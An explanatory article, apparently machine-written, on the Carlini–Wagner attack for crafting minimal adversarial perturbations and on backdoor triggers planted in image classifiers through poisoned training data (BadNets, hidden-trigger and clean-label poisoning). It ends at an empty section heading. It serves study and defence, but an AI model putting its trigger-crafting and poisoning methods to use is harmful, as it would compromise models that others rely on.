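# The Carlini–Wagner attack and its use in making hidden backdoor triggers

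## Adversarial examples, backdoors and distortion budgets

The Carlini–Wagner attack finds the smallest change to an image that makes a neural network give it a chosen wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced it to test how well networks resist such changes. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model, often through its training data, so that it behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems and defences against them. Researchers have since used the Carlini–Wagner attack, parts of it and several related methods to make triggers faint, disguise the tampering and recover triggers from suspect models.

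### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable weights. Its input is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey-scale image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Each number ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The list passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. The classifier's label is the class with the largest of these numbers.

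Suppose the logits for a photograph are 2.0 for dog, 1.0 for cat and 0.1 for horse. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is dog. An attacker who wants the label cat has to raise the cat logit above the others. The margin is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. Here it is −1.0, and the attacker has to make it positive.

Attackers can use gradients to find adversarial examples. In training, a computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. This gives one number per pixel, whose sign shows which way to move the pixel and whose size shows how much the move matters. The fast gradient sign method, one of the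 simplest attacks, uses only the signs. It shifts every pixel at once by the same small amount, in the direction given by that pixel's sign.

Each shift has almost no effect alone, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values to shift. If the margin responds to each value with an average slope of 0.001, moving every value by 2/255 (two brightness steps in an ordinary image file) would raise the margin by about 1.2, enough to change the network's label from dog to cat. This calculation assumes that the network responds roughly linearly, which is a fair approximation for small changes.

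An adversarial example is an input altered so that an unmodified model misclassifies it, and the change is called the perturbation, written δ. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their altered images were indistinguishable from the originals to the eye. The same altered image also often fooled networks with other architectures or training data, which matters a good deal for attackers who cannot see the model they are attacking.

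### Measuring the change

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner use the three that dominate the literature:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

If the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) is added to a four-pixel grey-scale image, two pixels change, so L0 is 2. L2 is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and L∞ is 0.04.

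The three norms can rank the same changes differently. In a 28 × 28 image, changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 0.28 and an L∞ of 0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2, but an L0 of 1 and an L∞ of 0.28. A distortion budget, written ε, is the largest distortion an attacker allows, and it means little unless the norm and the pixel scale are stated. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some papers write the same budget as 8, using a scale from 0 to 255.

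None of these norms matches what people notice. For *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked online participants to increase a change to a picture step by step until they could just notice it, and analysed the results of the 42 who passed attention checks. On a picture of a cat, the median threshold was 35 brightness steps for a box of 8 × 12 pixels but 12 steps for a box of 101 × 101, so a single L∞ limit cannot fit both. A single L2 limit has the same problem. On a picture of a macaw, people noticed an adversarial pattern at an L2 of about 1,049 (on the 0–255 scale), but tolerated about 4,402 when the change pulled every value evenly towards mid-grey.

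One comparison shows that no Lp norm reliably measures how noticeable a perturbation is. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have equal size under every Lp norm. Yet when 288 red values in a picture of a cat were altered, participants noticed the change at 37 steps per value if it fell on the cat's eyes, and at 62 if it was scattered over the picture.

Norms also fail for changes other than added noise. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift produces a large distance even though people barely notice it. Deleting a few important edges can change what people see while producing only a small distance. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in these norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Carlini and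 Wagner concede this but use the norms because earlier work did and because results need a common measure. That is reasonable, but it limits what a distortion budget can establish. A trigger within 8/255 is small, but finding out whether people overlook it requires testing it on people. Even Sen and colleagues' thresholds may be too strict for practice, since their participants could look back at the original image and someone inspecting real data usually has no original.

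### The smallest change, or the best one within a budget

With a measure in hand, an attacker can pose the problem in two ways. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort gradient-based attacks on this basis. A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works at all:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the classifier labelling x + δ as the target t.

A fixed-budget attack sets the size in advance and looks for the perturbation that does the most damage:

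maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. (To reach a chosen target, the attacker minimises the loss for that target instead.) In both cases the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest distortion that makes a model misclassify an image. Szegedy and colleagues' original method had the same aim. It replaced the requirement that the model output the wrong label, which is hard to optimize directly, with a weighted sum of distortion and loss, then searched for the weighting that gave the successful image closest to the original.

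Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard answer to the fixed-budget question. It repeats one step:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ loss(x′, y)) )

The part inside the brackets moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then replaces the result with the nearest image within the budget. Under an L∞ budget of 0.03, a pixel that is 0.05 from its original value is moved back to 0.03 from it, and a pixel that is 0.02 away is unchanged. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step version, with α equal to the whole budget.

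Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it relies on gradients alone. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the runs ended at different perturbations, but the final losses clustered tightly. They acknowledged that a much better perturbation could exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

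PGD does not minimize distortion within its budget, so a run with a budget of 0.03 can use all of it even if a change of 0.01 would have been enough. A minimum-distortion attack searches for the smallest change that works on each test image. Once it has found a working distance for every image, the share of distances at or below ε is its success rate at that ε. One set of distances therefore gives the success rate at every budget, while a single PGD run gives it at only one. The distances are upper limits on the smallest change that would work, since a better search might find something smaller.

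The choice of a single budget can change how defended models rank. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) started with the rankings from AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, at one reference budget, and then varied the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under L2.

For a trigger, the minimum-distortion problem is to find the faintest pattern that still works, and the fixed-budget problem is to find the most reliable pattern at a given faintness. A trigger has to work on many images, so the smallest change that fools a model on one image does not determine how faint or reliable a trigger can be.

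### Backdoors: the BadNets experiments

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration of a backdoor. They started with a network that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 99.5% accuracy. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the digit images are always dark. They copied randomly chosen training images, gave each copy the bright pixel and a false label, and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. Ordinary training teaches the network both behaviours, because it lowers its error on the unaltered images by reading the digits and on the altered ones by responding to the pixel.

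Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's chosen label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images that already belong to the target class from the ASR, since the model could give them that label without the backdoor. An attacker needs both numbers to be high, because a drop in clean accuracy would reveal the backdoor in the first routine test.

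Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the ASR never fell below 99.9%. They then backdoored a network that detects US traffic signs, so that it would label a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the stop sign had a picture about the size of a Post-it note on it. The ASR was 90.3% with a yellow square, 94.2% with a bomb and 93.7% with a flower. Average clean accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The attack also worked with an actual Post-it note on a stop sign near their office.

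In another of their experiments, the poisoned labels were random wrong ones. The yellow square alone lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%. Comparing the two networks shows that most of the effect came from the tampering.

An attacker making an adversarial example computes a perturbation to suit a model's fixed weights, exploiting what Gu and colleagues call "bugs in non-malicious models". A backdoor attacker can choose almost any pattern and change the weights to suit it. Unlike most adversarial perturbations, which work on one image, a trigger works on all of them. The distinction is not sharp, because a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools an untouched network on most images, can act as a trigger without any tampering. When an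 optimised pattern succeeds on a backdoored model, it is therefore worth measuring how well it does on a clean model as a control.

### Two meanings of "hidden"

The BadNets triggers were visible both in use and in the training data, and anyone who checked the labels could find the false ones. Researchers later tried to conceal either the triggers or the false labels, and the word "hidden" came to refer to either kind of concealment.

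A backdoor trigger can be hidden in two senses. An imperceptible trigger is too faint to notice in the input, and the distortion budget applies to the trigger itself. In hidden-trigger poisoning, the trigger never appears in the training data, and the budget applies to the poisoned training images while the trigger has no budget. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) used a clearly visible patch of 30 × 30 pixels on images of 224 × 224. The poisoned training images did not contain the patch, carried correct-looking labels, and differed from ordinary photographs by at most 16 steps out of 255.

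*Sleeper Agent* (2021) likewise distinguishes hidden triggers from "invisible" ones, where techniques such as slight warping conceal the trigger in the input. The two properties are independent and suit different attackers. Saha and colleagues deliberately preferred a visible patch because a faint pattern over the whole image requires the attacker to alter many pixels when triggering the backdoor, and they judged ease of triggering more important than visibility. That seems right for an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, but it is much less obvious for one who uploads image files.

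Dirty-label poisoning, as in BadNets, gives the altered images false labels. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct, so a person who checks the images against them finds nothing wrong.

### Who controls what

How an attacker can build a trigger depends on what they can touch. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks: control of training data, of the model, of test inputs and of source code, access to the model through queries, and a limit on control over labels. It notes that backdoor poisoning is unusual in needing control of both training data and test inputs, because someone has to plant the association and someone has to show the trigger later. The cases in the literature mostly involve one of these positions:

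| Attacker's position | Controls | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some training images, and their labels if the attack is dirty-label | The training procedure and the final weights |
| Model supplier | Training data, labels, loss function and weights | The user's private test images, and any later retraining |
| User of a surrogate | A model of their own, with all its gradients | The victim's weights and gradients |

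An attacker who supplies the model has the most freedom. In Gu and colleagues' version, a customer sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the trained model if it is accurate enough on held-out images. The supplier may do anything that passes this test, including writing a special loss function. Guo and colleagues call this full control, and point out that the customer can defend only by examining the finished model and its inputs. Later retraining weakens the supplier's influence but may not remove it. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

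An attacker who only supplies data is more limited than one who runs the training, and how limited depends on how the victim trains. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) distinguishes victims who hand training to a third party, victims who train from scratch on data they gathered, and victims who fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning is easier to attack with poisoned data than training from scratch, because the attacker may be able to download and study the same starting model.

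The Carlini–Wagner attack and PGD both need gradients, and Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the network. A model supplier has that access, but a data supplier does not. If the victim trains from scratch, the model does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the images. Attackers without access usually run the search on a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers. *Sleeper Agent* periodically retrains its surrogates on the poisoned images during the search, so that the gradients come from a model already trained on them.

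## How the Carlini–Wagner attack works

The attack starts from the minimum-distortion problem that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which is to find the smallest perturbation δ that gives an image x the target label t and keeps its pixel values valid. The limits on pixel values are easy to enforce by clipping any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. The label constraint is much harder to enforce, because a slight change to a pixel almost never changes the label, so the label's gradient is zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show where the boundary lies. PGD avoids this difficulty by constraining the size of δ instead, which it can enforce with a projection step. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that no such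 simple projection exists for a constraint on the model's prediction.

Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised the weighted sum c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), adjusting the constant c by search. They noted that this would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation. Carlini and Wagner also minimised a weighted sum, but they changed the loss, the handling of pixel limits and the optimiser.

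### Turning the label into a number

The attack needs a function f that is zero or negative when the classifier gives the target label and positive otherwise. The constraint then reads f(x + δ) ≤ 0, which is a statement about a number that varies smoothly with the pixels. Carlini and Wagner move this number into the quantity to minimise, which for the L2 version is

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

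A larger trade-off constant c gives more weight to misclassification relative to keeping the distortion small. In Szegedy and colleagues' formula, a larger constant has the opposite effect because it multiplies the distortion.

For f, the attack uses

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The difference of logits is the margin with its sign reversed, so f is simply the larger of −margin and −κ. In the earlier example of a dog photograph with the target cat, f starts at 1.0. If a perturbation brings the dog and cat logits to 1.7 and 1.3, f falls to 0.4.

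If the confidence parameter κ is 0, f reaches 0 when the cat logit equals the dog logit, and stays there however much higher the cat logit goes. Beyond that point, only the distortion term changes, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the search settles at the boundary between the two labels. If κ is positive, f keeps falling until the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by κ. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, accordingly defines confidence as the margin between logits necessary for success.

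Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured distortion, and raised it when they wanted adversarial examples that would also fool other networks. κ is in units of logits, so its effect depends on how large a network's logits are. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average on one of their networks, and to 482 on a version trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to resist attacks, so a κ of 5 is demanding on the ordinary network but negligible on the distilled one.

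If the attacker will accept any wrong label, they swap the roles of the logits. The function becomes max(Z(x′)ᵧ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y}, −κ), where y is the original label. It falls as the highest logit among the other classes gains on the logit for y.

### A linear example

The balance between the two terms is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Take an image of two pixels and a network with two classes, and let the logits depend linearly on the pixels. Ignore the limits on pixel values. The target trails by 5 logits, and the gradient of the margin is (3, 4), so each unit added to the first pixel raises the margin by 3 and each unit added to the second raises it by 4. After a perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) the margin is

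−5 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂.

The margin rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A perturbation of length s in that direction raises the margin by 5s, so a length of 1 gives the required increase of 5. The shortest perturbation that works is therefore (0.6, 0.8), which raises the margin by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

Along this direction, with κ = 0, the attack's objective is

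s² + c · max(5 − 5s, 0).

While the target still trails, making the perturbation slightly longer adds distortion at a rate of 2s and reduces the weighted f at a rate of 5c. Gradient descent stops where the two rates are equal, at s = 2.5c, unless it reaches the boundary at s = 1 first. With c = 0.2 it stops at a length of 0.5, and the target is still 2.5 logits behind. Any c below 0.4 fails in this way. With any larger c, the push towards the target is still stronger than the pull of the distortion term when s reaches 1. At that point f becomes flat, the push disappears and the perturbation grows no further. The answer is (0.6, 0.8) whether c is 0.5 or 500. (The logits are exactly equal there, so a real run has to end slightly past it.)

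With κ = 5, the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit by at least 5. The margin must therefore rise by 10, so the perturbation doubles in length to 2 and becomes (1.2, 1.6). The smallest workable c also doubles, to 0.8.

The same reasoning gives a general rule for linear logits. If the target trails by G and the margin's gradient has length ‖g‖, the shortest perturbation has length (G + κ)/‖g‖ and the smallest workable c is 2(G + κ)/‖g‖². Both depend on the image and the network. Halving the network's sensitivity to its pixels doubles the length of the perturbation but quadruples the smallest workable c, which is one reason no single value of c suits every case.

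### Why the attack uses logits

Many functions are positive when the classifier is right and negative or zero when it is wrong. Carlini and Wagner tested seven such functions, each written to push the image away from its correct label, on 1,000 random cases. In the table, p is the probability of the correct class and p′ is the highest other probability, while z and z′ are the corresponding logits. Softplus(u) is log(1 + eᵘ), a smooth version of max(u, 0). The results use the tanh substitution, which the attack uses to keep pixels valid.

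| Function | Formula | Mean L2 distortion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log p + 1 | 2.03 | 100% |
| Hinge on probabilities | max(p − p′, 0) | 1.34 | 78% |
| Soft hinge on probabilities | softplus(p − p′) − log 2 | 1.33 | 53% |
| Excess over one half | max(p − 0.5, 0) | 1.58 | 73% |
| Log of remaining probability | −log(2 − 2p) | 1.11 | 100% |
| Hinge on logits | max(z − z′, 0) | 1.11 | 100% |
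| Soft hinge on logits | softplus(z − z′) − log 2 | 1.13 | 100% |

The hinge loss on logits tied for the lowest distortion, and Carlini and Wagner built their attack on it, adding the target class and κ. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier papers suggested most often, needed nearly twice the distortion. The three functions that use plain probabilities failed in a fifth to a half of cases. Their mean distortions probably exclude those failures, which would make the functions look better than they are.

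In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) admits that two of the formulas printed in the comparison are wrong. The errors are constants that rescaling would fix, and the final attack uses neither formula, but he says the mistakes may be why other functions did better. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the logit hinge works than that all the lower-ranked functions deserved their rankings.

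Softmax explains most of the pattern. When one logit is far above the others, softmax gives that class a probability very close to 1, and small changes to the logits barely alter it. In the linear example, the correct class leads by 5 logits and has a probability of 0.993. Raising the target's logit by 1 changes the hinge on logits by 1 but the hinge on probabilities by only about 0.02. With a lead of 20 logits, the slope of the probability hinge is about four billionths, so a gradient-based attack has almost no gradient to follow.

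Taking a logarithm can undo this flattening. For a network with two classes, −log(2 − 2p) and the soft hinge on logits are algebraically the same function, which is presumably why their results are so close. The choice between probabilities and logits therefore matters less than whether the function has a useful slope where the search begins and is flat where the search should end.

Cross-entropy on the correct label has the reverse shape. In a two-class network, its slope with respect to the margin equals 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. In the linear example, the slope is 0.007 at the original image, rises to 0.5 at the boundary, and approaches 1 as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. Rony and colleagues observe that this loss often starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, and the gradient's size changes so much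 that a suitable step size is hard to find.

*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) attributes Carlini and Wagner's choice to this vanishing gradient. Carlini and Wagner themselves explain the cross-entropy result differently. The attacker's version of the loss has no lower limit, so once the label has changed, the attack can keep reducing the loss by moving further from the original, and it produces "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples". They discuss vanishing gradients mainly in connection with defensive distillation, where the gradient of the probabilities was so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero.

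Both faults appear if cross-entropy replaces the hinge in the linear example and gradient descent starts at the original image and moves in small steps. For every c up to about 4.4, the descent stops close to the start, because the cross-entropy's slope there is too weak to overcome the distortion term. Just above that value, the descent continues, but the slope gets close to its maximum and the perturbation grows to a length of about 11, though a length of 1 would be enough. An implementation that saves the closest success during the descent would avoid the worst of this. Even so, no value of c makes the descent settle at a successful perturbation shorter than about 1.35.

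The usual cross-entropy for a chosen target, −log pₜ, works better. Its slope is steep at the original image and shrinks once the target class has the highest score. In the linear example, it finds the perturbation of length 1 at c = 0.8. But the slope never reaches zero, so a larger c adds unnecessary distortion. The perturbation's length is about 1.5 at c = 10 and 2.0 at c = 100, whereas with the hinge on logits it is 1 at both values.

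The attack therefore has to read the network's logits. Carlini's released software for the L0 version checks for this and stops with an error if the model's outputs are all between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

### Finding the smallest workable c

A very large c suits the linear example but not real networks, because they are nonlinear. With such a c, distortion has almost no effect on the first steps, which follow the direction in which f falls fastest. From the original image, that direction may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 with the hinge on probabilities. Below 1 the attack rarely succeeded. Between 1 and 100 the exact value made little difference, and above 100 the results got worse.

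Carlini and Wagner found that the best choice is often the smallest c that still produces the wrong label, because gradient descent then reduces both terms together. This choice gave a distortion within 5% of the best found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. In the remaining 2%, the gap was larger, which shows that the penalty method can fall well short of solving the constrained problem it replaces.

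The attack finds this c by a modified binary search. The code in Carlini (2016), *l2_attack.py*, starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 after each failure until a run succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. A run counts as a success only if the target leads by κ. The program also saves the closest successful image from any iteration of any run, so it can return that image even if a later step spoils it.

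In the linear example with κ = 0, the program's default nine steps would begin with 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which fail, and 1, which succeeds. The program would then try the midpoints 0.55 (success), 0.325 (failure), 0.4375 (success), 0.381 (failure) and 0.409 (success). The search closes in on 0.4, though every success gives the same perturbation. The search is more useful on a nonlinear network, where the successes would give different perturbations.

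The attack takes a lot of computation. In the test of the seven functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 search steps with 10,000 iterations of gradient descent at each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image. They used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step for each variable according to the recent history of its gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged nearly ten times faster. Many of the iterations were a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time.

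Fixing c instead of searching for it saves time, as the CleverHans report mentions, but the best value can vary widely between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on handwritten digits with nine search steps, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, or from about 0.0005 to 32. A value in the middle would be too small for some images and needlessly large for others. They also found that the attack often needed a higher c against networks that had undergone adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples. That fits the rule from the linear example if such training makes a network less sensitive to changes in pixels.

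The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack doesn't need the constant c, which the Carlini–Wagner attack uses to balance keeping the change small against getting the image misclassified. Each DDN step follows the cross-entropy gradient, rescaled to a fixed length so that the gradient's changing size doesn't affect the step. The attack then projects the result onto a sphere around the original image. The sphere shrinks by a small factor if the altered image is already misclassified, and grows otherwise. An untargeted DDN attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs took under 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

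Researchers still use the Carlini–Wagner attack, although it requires a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally more powerful than the fast gradient sign method, more computationally demanding, and often a stronger benchmark for defences. In their recent test, Scionis and colleagues limit each attack to 1,000 passes through the network, and one gradient calculation takes two passes (one forward, one backward). The full Carlini–Wagner search from 2016 would need several hundred times that limit.

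### Keeping pixels valid with tanh

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a limit the example has so far left out. Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser, L-BFGS-B, that handles such limits itself. Adam does not, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of adding them.

One method Carlini and Wagner used to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 was to clip the image after every step, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. They called this projected gradient descent, but the projection only enforces the pixel range, whereas in the attack now known as PGD it enforces a limit on distortion. Clipping interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because it changes the image without updating that information.

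Another was to clip only the copy of the optimiser's variable that goes into f. This can leave the search stuck on a flat spot. Suppose the variable for one pixel has reached 1.3. The network receives 1, and would still receive 1 if the variable moved to 1.2 or 1.4, so the gradient of f for that pixel is zero, even if a value of 0.9 would work better.

The attack instead uses a change of variable. For each pixel it introduces a new number wᵢ, which can take any value, and sets

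xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02. The optimiser can now change w freely, and every image it produces is valid. Written out in full, the L2 attack searches for the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

The substitution makes pixels less sensitive to changes in w near the ends of the range, where tanh flattens out. A small change in w moves the pixel by half that amount at w = 0, but by only 0.035 times that amount at w = 2. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so Carlini's program first pulls every value in very slightly from the limits. Pixels that start near the limits have tiny gradients, but Adam largely compensates by adjusting the step for each variable separately.

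With the hinge on logits, the tanh substitution gave the lowest mean distortion, at 1.11, compared with 1.16 for clipping the input to f and 1.27 for clipping after each step. With the soft hinge on logits, tanh and clipping after each step were almost level, at 1.13 and 1.14. With cross-entropy, tanh was the worst of the three. The choice of f matters more than the way of enforcing pixel limits, so a later method that borrows only the tanh substitution does not gain most of the attack's strength.

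### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner ran the L2 attack from several random starting points. They drew these from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. The restarts reduced distortion by 12% on average. Carlini's program omits them and begins each run at the original image, so a result from "the Carlini–Wagner attack" may have been produced without them. Scionis and colleagues note that different configurations of the same minimum-distortion attack may return different solutions for the same image.

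Saving the result creates another problem, because the optimiser treats brightness as continuous but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack solves the continuous problem, then rounds each value to the nearest whole number. If a pixel began at a whole number, rounding erases a change of 0.0015 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is about 0.4 of a brightness step, and turns a change of 0.003 into one full step.

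Carlini and Wagner note that rounding pixel values to whole numbers rarely affects the fast gradient sign method when that method changes every value by 10% of the range. Their own attack made much smaller changes and left images right at the classifier's decision boundary, so a little rounding error could restore the correct label. When that happened, they repaired the image with a greedy search over whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. They measured their reported success rates after rounding. Faint triggers stored in image files can have the same problem, because saving the file may remove a pattern that works only in floating-point numbers.

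Five years later, Carlini judged the attack "too complicated". He listed Adam, the 10,000 iterations, the 20 search steps and the tanh substitution, and recalled that each had improved the results by about 5%. Together they made the attack slow and hard to understand. He thought PGD, which uses plain gradient descent without these additions, was better because it was simpler. His list doesn't include the logit-based loss, probably because replacing cross-entropy with it nearly halved the distortion, as the table of seven functions shows.

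### The L0 version: changing the fewest pixels

The L2 attack relies on squared distance changing smoothly, but L0, the number of changed pixels, changes in jumps. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.2 to 0.1 doesn't affect L0, which drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. The gradient of L0 is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to find which pixels to leave unchanged.

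Carlini and Wagner get round this by using the L2 attack repeatedly:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f at the altered image. The size of this product estimates how much the pixel contributed to the misclassification.
3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, and repeat until it fails. The last success is the answer.

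In the linear example, the L2 attack returns (0.6, 0.8). The first pixel contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the margin and the second contributes 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The L0 attack freezes the first pixel because it contributes less. Closing the gap of 5 with the second pixel alone takes a change of 5 / 4 = 1.25. Freezing the second pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the L0 attack returns (0, 1.25), which alters one pixel instead of two.

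Carlini and Wagner tried the seemingly simpler method of freezing the pixel that had changed least, but the resulting L0 distortion was 1.5 times higher. A small change to a pixel can still matter a great deal if the network is sensitive to that pixel.

An earlier attack by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding the ones that looked most useful. Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels is better because each step starts from a complete adversarial example, and it is easier to tell which pixels that example can do without than to guess which ones might become useful. Their method is still greedy and never unfreezes a pixel, so it can end with a set it cannot shrink even though a smaller one exists elsewhere in the image.

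To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. The attack also replaces the binary search for c with a faster method, which starts with a very small c, doubles it after each failure, and gives up when c passes a fixed limit. The program in Carlini (2016), *l0_attack.py*, saves more time by freezing several low-impact pixels per round. The maximum depends on how many pixels have changed. With 400 changed pixels, the program freezes at most six per round, and fewer if it reaches a pixel that contributes substantially. By default it treats a pixel's three colour values as a unit, because changing only the red value still counts as changing the pixel.

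### The L∞ version: limiting the largest change

The L∞ norm has a gradient in most places, but it is of little use here. The norm equals the largest single change, so a penalty on it affects only one value at a time. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.500 and another by 0.499. The penalty acts only on the first, so the second can still grow, and the next step may leave the first at 0.499 and the second at 0.500. The penalty then acts only on the second. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent could alternate like this with almost no progress.

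Their solution is to penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ. The attack minimises

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The penalty now applies to all changes above the threshold τ at once, and changes below τ add nothing to it. τ starts at 1, the full pixel range. If the attack finds a solution in which every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from that solution. It stops when some change stays above τ. As in the L0 version, c starts very low and doubles after each failure.

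For the linear example, the best L∞ perturbation changes both pixels equally. A change of t in each raises the margin by 7t, so the required increase of 5 takes t = 5/7, or about 0.714. The threshold τ goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, all of which allow a large enough change. The next value, 0.656, could raise the margin by only 4.6, so the attack stops with a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 0.729, about 2% more than necessary. Because τ shrinks in steps of 10%, the result can be slightly larger than the smallest possible perturbation even when every run of gradient descent works perfectly.

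Each version gives up something on the norms that it does not minimise, as the exact solutions to the linear example show:

| Norm to minimise | Best perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| L0 | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| L∞ | (0.714, 0.714) | 2 | 1.01 | 0.714 |

The differences between the versions are modest with only two pixels but large in a photograph with thousands. There, the L0 version makes strong changes in a few places, while the L∞ version makes weak changes across much of the image.

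## How small the perturbations are: defensive distillation and later tests

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on defensive distillation, a way of training a network that had cut the success rate of an earlier attack from about 95% to 0.5%. Few other defences of the time promised as much. The new attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried on the defended networks, usually with a perturbation not much larger than on ordinary networks.

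### What defensive distillation does

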